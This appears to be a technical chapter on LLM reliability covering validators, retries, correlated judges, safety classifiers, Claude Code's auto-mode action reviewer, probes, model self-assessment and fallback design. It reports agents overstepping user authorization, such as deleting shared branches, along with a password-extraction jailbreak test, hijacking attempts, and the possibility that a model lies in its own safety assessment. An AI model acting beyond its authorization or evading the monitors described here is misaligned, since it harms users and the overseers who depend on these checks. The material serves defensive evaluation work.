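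A check can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Iyengar studied a coding agent on 492 software problems, using an LLM as a validator to accept or reject each repair. With one attempt per problem, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the validator rejected nearly a quarter of the correct repairs. Iyengar counts a missing answer as a failure, but the same filter may still be worthwhile if a person can take over when it rejects a repair.

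### Why later attempts are worth less

Real systems receive both easy and hard inputs, and the hard ones are retried more often. Suppose 90% of inputs have p = 0.8 and 10% have p = 0.1, with the same validator as before.

| Attempt | Hard inputs among those that reach it | Right answers among those released on it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 92.8% |
| Second | 29% | 87.6% |
| Third | 59% | 74.8% |
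| Fourth | 84% | 56.0% |
| Fifth | 95% | 42.5% |

Allowing more attempts therefore lowers the overall accuracy of the released answers, even though accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the program should stop after the fourth attempt, because more than half of the answers released on the fifth are wrong. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, an attempt is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the answers released on it are right, so the program should stop after the second.

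Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. The original tests served as the validator, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether a program was right. A right program scored one point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost between zero and eight points, and returning no program scored zero. Even with computation counted as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for some weak models when penalties were high. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong.

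A better generator's mistakes can be harder for the validator to catch. Iyengar found that the share of wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl's group, but that group measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which was higher for weaker models. Both results can be true because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes, even though a larger share of them are subtle enough to pass. If Vicuna wrote 10% of its programs correctly and GPT-4o 90% (round figures for illustration), 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

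A developer who replaces the generator must therefore measure *b* again. Changing the threshold can help if the validator gives a score, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold to change. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. The difference disappeared after Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

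Trying a different model can help more than sampling the same one again. If a second model has p = 0.5 on inputs that are hard for the first, 83% of its released answers on those inputs are right, compared with 35% of the first model's. This assumes that the validator is no worse at spotting the second model's mistakes than the first's.

### When checking is easier than answering

Many problems take longer to solve than to check. Checking a filled-in sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. A program can test a proposed timetable for clashes much faster than it can find one without clashes, and it can multiply two numbers much faster than it can recover them from their product. For such problems, a simple validator can be reliable even when the generator rarely succeeds.

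In other cases, checking takes as much work as answering. Melliar-Smith thought a rigorous acceptance test would generally take about as much work as the calculation it checked. It can even take more. For example, adding one item to a large ordered data structure changes only a few entries, but checking that the whole structure is still in order means reading all of them. A validator checking whether a historian's explanation of a war is sound needs much of the knowledge that the historian needed to write it. For the airline's assistant, checking an answer against the right policy paragraph is easy, but checking that the paragraph is the right one may be as hard as answering the question.

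Formal mathematics is the clearest case of checking that is reliable and takes little compute. For a proof checker, *b* is close to zero, so nearly every released proof is valid, however many attempts fail first. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one valid proof is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.3% after 5,000. Stroebl and colleagues list eight papers up to 2024 that used a proof checker in this way. Instead of starting again, the model can also repair the step where the checker reports an error and submit the new version. A bad revision wastes time, but a sound checker will still reject a false proof.

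Without a reliable checker, a system may fail to select a right answer that its model has produced. Iyengar found that, across thousands of samples per problem, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer for 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems. A majority vote among the samples chose the right answer for only about 43%. A perfect checker would have raised accuracy to 98% without any change to the model.

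### Choosing the answer with the highest score

A program can generate many candidates and release the one with the highest score, instead of accepting the first answer that passes. Each score reflects both the answer's quality and the validator's error in judging it, so the highest-scoring of many candidates is often one that the validator has overrated.

Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 contains a persuasive but wrong argument that the validator scores above every right answer. The chance of selecting such a candidate rises from 0.1% with one candidate to 1% with 10, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

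Iyengar shows that when a system picks the highest-scoring candidate, its accuracy on an input approaches the share of right answers at the top of the score range as the number of candidates grows. This share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest score from a combination of verifiers was right 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when LLM judges accepted or rejected each answer. On graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest combined score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% when a single judge accepted or rejected each answer. A developer can't tell from the number of candidates which method is better, and has to test both on labelled examples from the intended task.

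### A model reviewing its own answer

The easiest validator to set up is the model that wrote the answer. The developer asks it to look for mistakes and write a corrected version. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way unless they received outside information about what was wrong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, recount that finding and a later survey's argument that some reported successes came from unfair comparisons or from setups that could not work in practice. For example, a test can overstate the benefit of self-correction by asking for a revision only when the first answer is known to be wrong.

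Stav and colleagues tested newer models on several kinds of task without giving them outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. Having the models review their answers removed 66% of the errors on average, and changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones.

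The results were less consistent on tasks that are harder to check. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy hardly changed. It had been right on only 35% of the problems at first, so it lost more than a third of its right answers. Average accuracy across all the models still rose on every benchmark. But a second look takes extra computation, and Stav's group compared it with a single answer, not with a vote that used the same amount of computation.

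Reasoning models may gain less from checking an answer and trying again because they already revise as they work. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special training in reasoning could recover from errors that researchers had inserted into their reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that further rounds of correction gave reasoning models limited improvement and took a lot of time. Developers can also train a model to correct itself, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods that use reinforcement learning. Such training may help the model make better use of what it knows, but it can't supply information that changes afterward, such as an airline's policy.

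### Judges that miss the same errors

A second model can supply knowledge the first lacks, but it may also share the first model's mistakes. Iyengar measured this with eight LLM judges and 11,015 wrong answers that a Llama model gave to MATH-500 problems. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of these answers.

Adding more judges did little to stop such answers. A randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers and 93.1% of the right ones, while a majority of nine judgements, each from a randomly chosen judge, accepted 53.4% and 95.5%. More judgements improve the accuracy of released answers only if they reduce the ratio *b*/*a*, and here it rose slightly. On the science questions, by contrast, nine judgements lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates, raised the accuracy of the final answer by 4.8 percentage points. The Llama model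 dates from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a different kind of judge would make different mistakes. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. The researchers compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-priced LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged 5,003 items from seven benchmarks, with questions such as whether a chemistry answer mentioned a required fact or how good an essay's grammar was. The researchers then compared the verdicts with people's.

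For each decision model, they then picked the 84 wrong verdicts in which it was most confident. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time and the same as the Decider 86.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%. Some of these errors are questionable, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people were on items where those people disagreed. The judges may also have lacked some of the conventions that the human raters followed. Still, a developer who wants verdicts that match the human ones would gain little by asking another of these judges.

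The overlap limits how much accuracy a fallback judge can add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to an LLM judge. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. With more expensive LLMs as the second judge, it beat the best of all the judges by at most 1.7 points. Such a system can still save a lot of money, since the LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models.

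A judge can also adopt an error from the answer it is checking. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) looked at questions that a reviewing model had answered correctly alone but the first model had got wrong. After reading the first model's answer, the reviewer kept its own correct answer on 65% of mathematics questions and 44% of knowledge questions. When it reviewed its own answer instead, it kept the correct answer on 99.8% of mathematics questions and 91% of knowledge questions. Models may prefer their own answers, but either way they tend to keep the answer they are shown. It may be safer to have the second model answer the question before seeing the first model's answer, and let the program compare the two.

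Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and calculated how much a second model can reveal. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% if their errors are independent, but 5% if the second model wrongly accepts only claims that the first does too. In the second case, disagreement never exposes a mistake by the better model. When they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better model's mistakes. They note that errors could overlap even more when models judge another model's writing instead of fixed claims.

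They also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. It scored 0.82 (chance is 0.5) on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. The detector worked as well with one model's internal activity as with both, so it seems to pick up signs of error in each model rather than a pattern of agreement between them. It could help people decide which answers to review, but a developer would need labelled examples from the intended task to get the higher score.

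A validator that makes the same errors as the generator can be almost useless. With *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2, 95% of released answers are right. If the validator shares most of the generator's errors, so that *b* is 0.8, the figure falls to 83%, barely above the 80% achieved without a validator. Developers should therefore measure *b* on the generator's own mistakes. Wrong answers that are easy to recognize, such as ones made up for a test, would make the validator look better than it is.

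### Repeated checking with regeneration

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) combines voting with retries. One model writes a response, and n copies of a checking model judge it separately. If at least k of them approve, the system releases the response. Otherwise, the first model writes a new one. The checkers vote on whether a response is acceptable, so, unlike in self-consistency, the responses don't have to agree with one another.

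Watts and Sokol tried this on two narrow tasks with old models. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, a customer-service chatbot running GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it, and it revealed the password in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, the system generated responses until it had released 1,000 on each task. Of these, 15.6% were wrong in the first task and 3.2% revealed the password in the second. Each released answer in the first task cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

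The improvement on the password task is smaller than it first appears. The chatbot revealed the password in 168 of its 1,137 responses during the main test, or 15%, compared with 22% in the first trials. The checkers let 32 of those 168 through. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predictions for these results match its formulas only for a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, the simpler of its two formulas would predict failure rates of about 3.7% and 0.4%.

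The simpler formula assumes that the checkers are equally likely to approve every wrong response. The second lets that likelihood vary from one wrong response to another, and it predicted rates of 17.2% and 4.2%, slightly above those measured. Watts and Sokol extend this formula to much larger numbers of checkers and estimate that achieving a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer on the first task and 160 times as much on the second.

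Those estimates rest on 100 sampled responses for the first task and 50 for the second. Watts and Sokol prove that failures can become arbitrarily rare if some safe response has a higher chance of approval than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when there are so many possible responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 is wrong but every checker always approves it. The system will release a wrong answer at least once in 10,000 demands, however many checkers it has. A sample of 100 responses would miss such a response 99% of the time.

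## Classifiers that screen outputs and actions

After validation, the airline's assistant passes its answer to a classifier that checks only for defined kinds of unacceptable content. Similar classifiers can block an agent's actions, such as a command that deletes shared files. Even a classifier with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms when the content or action it screens for is rare. A second classifier helps only to the extent that it errs on different inputs.

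### Score, threshold and decision

The classifier gives each text a score, and the program flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the airline screens its assistant's replies for other customers' personal details (the figures here are invented). With a threshold of 0.3, the program misses 5% of the replies that contain such details and flags 6% of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.8, it misses 30% and flags only 0.2% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups' scores more widely.

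The score can come from a small separate model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one with open weights that screens requests and returns a verdict, a category and a confidence level. An application can use these to block a clear case of cyber-abuse automatically and send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a person. A general-purpose LLM can also produce the score if the developer gives it suitable instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several prompted or specially trained Claude models at once, each looking for one type of harm.

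A *linear probe* needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses the main model's internal activity. The model computes thousands of intermediate numbers as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

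A classifier can score the finished answer, which provides the most evidence but delays the reply. It can also screen during streaming, scoring the answer as the model writes it and stopping it partway if necessary, but this creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token of a harmless 1,000-token answer had an independent one in 10,000 chance of triggering a flag, the program would cut off 9.5% of such answers.

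Cunningham's group trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't stop an answer. Their training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful answer may open harmlessly. If two answers share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5. The group's method gives most weight to the tokens where the probe detects the strongest evidence of harm, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score.

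### Reviewing an agent's actions before they run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each such action. Users accepted 93% of these requests and over time paid less attention to what they were approving, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions in the user's place.

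Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo. The rest, including shell commands and web requests, go to a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6, which works in two stages:

1. The first stage answers yes or no with a single token. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
2. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage receives the same text with a different final instruction, reasons in writing and decides.

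Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's explanations or the results that its tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve a command. When the engineers included explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on one of their tests. The classifier had the fewest misses when it received only the commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

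Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' real actions and misses on two other sets of actions. One set contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. For example, when asked to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The other set contained artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

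| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only cancel flags, so it can't catch anything that the first stage missed. It cancelled about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, along with 11% of its correct flags on overeager actions.

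The 17% figure represents nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, when a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. The fault looks systematic. Anthropic tried to fix it by changing the prompt, but the losses from every change outweighed the gains.

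### Why most alarms can be false

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and auto mode's measured rates of 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses hold in use, then a million actions include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the classifier catches 830 and misses 170. It also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,000 harmless actions. Therefore only about 17% of the actions it blocks are harmful, even though it correctly classifies 99.6% of harmless actions and 83% of harmful ones.

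If r is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = r(1 − m) / (r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f).

| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

A classifier can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the middle row, one in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, compared with about one in 5,900 of the actions that run. Whether this reduction justifies 4,000 needless blocks depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In auto mode a false alarm does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If a person had to investigate every alarm, about five out of six investigations would find no harmful action.

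By the same arithmetic, the first stage alone would catch 934 of the 1,000 harmful actions but raise about 85,000 false alarms. Adding the second stage misses 104 more harmful actions but removes about 81,000 false alarms, or nearly 780 for each extra miss. The second stage is therefore worth adding unless a harmful action does more damage than 780 needless blocks. A command that could wipe a company's database may well do that much damage, so a developer might send such commands straight to a person.

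Because dangerous actions are rare, a count of alarms is also hard to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its session transcripts included a denial, and the article presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions that are all harmless has about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Someone would have to read the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

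### The comparison with human approval

Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for users who approve every action carefully. Most users don't seem to be that careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The company had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous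 commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, who would suffer the damage themselves. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may be why auto mode missed fewer of them (11%) than of the overeager actions (17%). Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless requests, so the comparison leaves out false alarms, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

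Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so the auto mode figure would be lower if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

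Classifiers also miss problems when they lack information. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow a risky action because it didn't know enough about the user's environment. Apollo Research, a safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet, so miss rates on a fixed test set understate how often classifiers miss real attacks.

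Another outside evaluation was a weak test of the classifier, because attempts to hijack the agent almost never succeeded even without it. With no permission checks at all, only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded on average. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded.

### Combining detectors

With several detectors, a developer can block when any one of them flags, which lowers misses and raises false alarms, or only when all of them do, which has the opposite effect. An M-out-of-N rule lies between the two and blocks when at least M of N detectors flag. Nuclear plants use rules of this kind to decide when to shut down a reactor. If each detector flags an input independently with probability p, the chance that at least M of N flag it is

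Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed from k = M to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k detectors from N. For a harmless input, p is the false-alarm rate. For a harmful one, it is one minus the miss rate.

The table shows this for three detectors that each miss 20% of harmful inputs and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. In the last two columns, half of each detector's errors are shared by all three, and the other half are independent.

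| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 14.3% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% | 13.1% | 2.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% | 36.8% | 2.5% |

Blocking on any flag cuts misses to one twenty-fifth when the detectors are independent, but only to half when half their errors are shared, because no rule can catch an input that every detector misses. Shared errors limit the benefit of requiring agreement in the same way, so false alarms fall only to 2.5%. Shared errors also reduce each rule's drawback. For example, blocking on any flag gives 9.8% false alarms instead of 14.3%, because some of the false alarms coincide.

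Auto mode's two stages form an "all must flag" rule, which takes little compute because the second detector examines only what the first one flags. Under an "any" rule, the second detector has to examine everything the first one passes, which is nearly all the traffic.

In the August experiment, auto mode and the testers both stopped 137 of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked another 800, the testers rejected another 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Blocking every command that either one stopped would have caught 943, only 6 more than the 937 auto mode blocked by itself. Blocking only the commands that both stopped would have caught 137, fewer than the 143 the testers rejected by themselves.

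If the testers and auto mode had failed independently, the testers would have rejected about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They rejected 6 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. That difference is unlikely to be chance. People and the classifier probably found some of the same commands hard to recognize, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty would predict.

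Combining detectors that work in different ways can still reduce misses. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two separate classifiers of different sizes, using about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain harmful information. The probe and the larger classifier agreed less on how to rank the exchanges than the two classifiers did, although all three were trained on similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also gave fewer misses than averaging those of the two classifiers, and took less computation. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used for scoring, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

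Averaging detectors' scores uses more information than counting how many detectors flag a text. If one detector is nearly certain that a text is harmful and another scores it just below its threshold, a rule that requires both to flag it lets the text through, while an average would probably stop it.

A fixed rule can also back up a model. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, set Claude Code to refuse the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. Such a rule won't block a dangerous command that nobody listed, but it will block the listed ones even when a model might wrongly treat a vague request as the user's consent.

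### What screening costs

Cunningham's group built their classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier published version added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use. The newer design adds much less computation. The table compares the amount with that added by the group's own version of the earlier system.

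| Design | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for what it flags | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the larger classifier for what it flags | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third design, the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the computation because it had to read all the traffic, and about 10% of the traffic reached the larger classifier. The probe does the small classifier's job with almost no computation and sends on only 5.5% of the traffic. By these figures, the larger classifier's computation should fall from about 6.4% to 3.5% of what the earlier system added, which matches the total the group reports. If the earlier system really added 23%, the final one adds about 0.8%.

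For the final design, the group recorded what the system would have refused on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, it would have sent about 55,000 to the larger classifier and refused about 500. Some of those refusals would have been correct, so the false-alarm rate can hardly be above 0.05%. The final design's main advantage is that it takes less compute. The paper emphasizes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the group's own version of the earlier system already refused only 0.073%, and the two designs in between refused less than the final one.

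*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, with two thresholds. The probe decides cases it scores below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a prompted LLM decides the rest. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money but leaves more of the doubtful cases to the probe.

How much a false alarm affects the user depends on what the system does after the classifier flags something. A refusal ends the exchange, but for some flagged topics Claude Fable 5 passes the request to an older model, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* explains.

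### When the model judges its own conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic described a way to get a frontier model's judgement with little more computation than a probe needs. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the user has asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The server still has the conversation's intermediate results in memory, so the model doesn't have to process the conversation again. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation.

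Self-assessment by Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. More capable models did better. 凤凰网 reports that in tests of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96% at the same false-alarm rate.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so a conversation that both systems wrongly pass doesn't count as a miss. The training makes such shared errors more likely because Claude learned to write its assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and will tend to miss whatever that model misses.

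A 1% false-alarm rate is high when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. Anthropic therefore groups flags by organization each night and passes accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team, rather than acting on single flags. If false flags are independent, an account with 20 harmless conversations a day has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. For some users they aren't independent. A security researcher who tests systems with permission may set off the same false alarm in every conversation, so Anthropic's method lets an administrator describe approved work in the assessment instruction.

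Self-assessment is also better suited to reviewing accounts later than to blocking attacks live. When Anthropic tested it for live blocking, simulated attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, describes what Anthropic gives up when Claude judges its own exchanges. A small separate classifier may understand less of a long conversation, but whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate hasn't influenced it. In self-assessment, the same network judges the exchange with the persuasive text still in its input. Auto mode instead gives up context for independence by withholding the agent's explanations from its classifier. That classifier can be the same model as the agent, since auto mode launched with support for Sonnet 4.6. Its independence therefore comes more from different input than from a different network.

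A model may also be worse at judging its own mistakes than at judging a user's request. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions like those in training, the models' confidence followed their real accuracy. On other subjects, it followed how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model would have been confident in a wrong answer that it repeated every time. Tan's group found such self-consistent errors hard to detect.

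Detecting misuse seems to carry over to new subjects better. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many such cases, according to 凤凰网. One likely reason is that the model can see a request for help with fraud in the conversation, while a false statement about a refund may contain no sign that it is false.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so it doesn't miss all the same cases they do. It has also found cases in which Claude itself took actions the user hadn't authorized. But a model that set out to deceive its user could also lie in its assessment, and the most capable models, which are best at spotting misuse, might also be best at hiding such a lie. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and fixed rules that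 nothing the model says can change.

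## What the system does when a check fails

When a check rejects an answer, the airline's assistant tries again, and if that fails, it shows the customer the policy paragraph and passes the question to a member of staff. Other systems switch to a second model, decline to answer or stop. The right response depends on what went wrong and how much getting no answer would harm the user. Engineers have traditionally trusted a fallback because it was simple enough to verify, but the fallback for an LLM is often another LLM, which hasn't been verified either.

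### Seven responses

| Response | Failure it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same model | A lost connection, a brief overload, a random error | Systematic faults |
| Switch to another provider | An outage or a withdrawn service | Wrong answers that nobody detected |
| Switch to another model | A detected fault that the second model doesn't share | Faults that both models share |
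| Apply a fixed rule or template | A detected failure on a kind of question that someone foresaw | Everything nobody foresaw |
| Abstain | Missing knowledge that the model or a check recognizes | A user who still needs an answer |
| Hand over to a person | A detected failure that calls for judgement or authority | Errors the person also misses, and a queue |
| Stop | An action that would do more harm than inaction | Work left half done |

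Every response in the table starts only after something has detected the failure, and outages are much easier to detect than wrong answers. Suppose a provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time and 2% of its answers are wrong with no sign of error (invented figures). Adding an equally good provider that fails independently cuts the time without service from about 44 hours a year to 13 minutes. The share of wrong answers stays at 2%, because a wrong answer looks like a normal reply and the program doesn't switch providers.

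A developer also has to know which failures trigger a given fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a feature that resends a request to a second Claude model, but only when a safety classifier has declined it. If the first model is overloaded or the server fails, the developer's program must handle the error itself. If the second model is overloaded, the refusal stands, so a developer who reserves too little capacity will see more refusals at busy times.

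A model can become unavailable for legal reasons. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Retrying would have been useless for nearly three weeks, but any program that could switch to an older Claude model would have kept running without needing a second provider.

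Even a simple retry is risky when the model can take actions. If a refund request times out, the refund may have gone through and only the confirmation been lost, so a second attempt could refund the customer twice. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends *idempotent* calls, which have the same effect however often the program repeats them. For example, the program can give each refund a unique number, and the payment system can ignore a number it has already processed.

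### What counts as a safe state

A *fail-safe* system stops harmlessly when something fails, as a railway signal does when it loses its controls and turns red. A *fail-operational* system keeps working fully after a failure, as an aircraft's flight controls may have to because the aircraft can't stop in mid-air. *Graceful degradation* is between the two, with the system giving up some functions and keeping the essential ones. The airline's assistant degrades gracefully when it stops composing answers and shows the policy text instead.

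Most customer-service chatbots can safely make the customer wait when a check fails. But a customer who writes an hour before the claims deadline may lose the refund while the question sits in a queue, so the chatbot also needs a way to record when the customer asked.

A coding agent is harder to stop safely when it is halfway through a database change. Suppose it is moving a million customer addresses to a new table, deleting each from the old one as it goes, and a check blocks its next command after 400,000. If the agent simply stops, neither table has all the addresses, and a program that reads only one of them will miss some. The database needs to end up either as it was before the change or as it would be after the whole change. A *transaction* guarantees this, because the database either applies all the changes in it or restores the original. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't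 be part of a transaction. The agent can only compensate for these afterward, for example by sending a correction, so the strictest checks should come before them.

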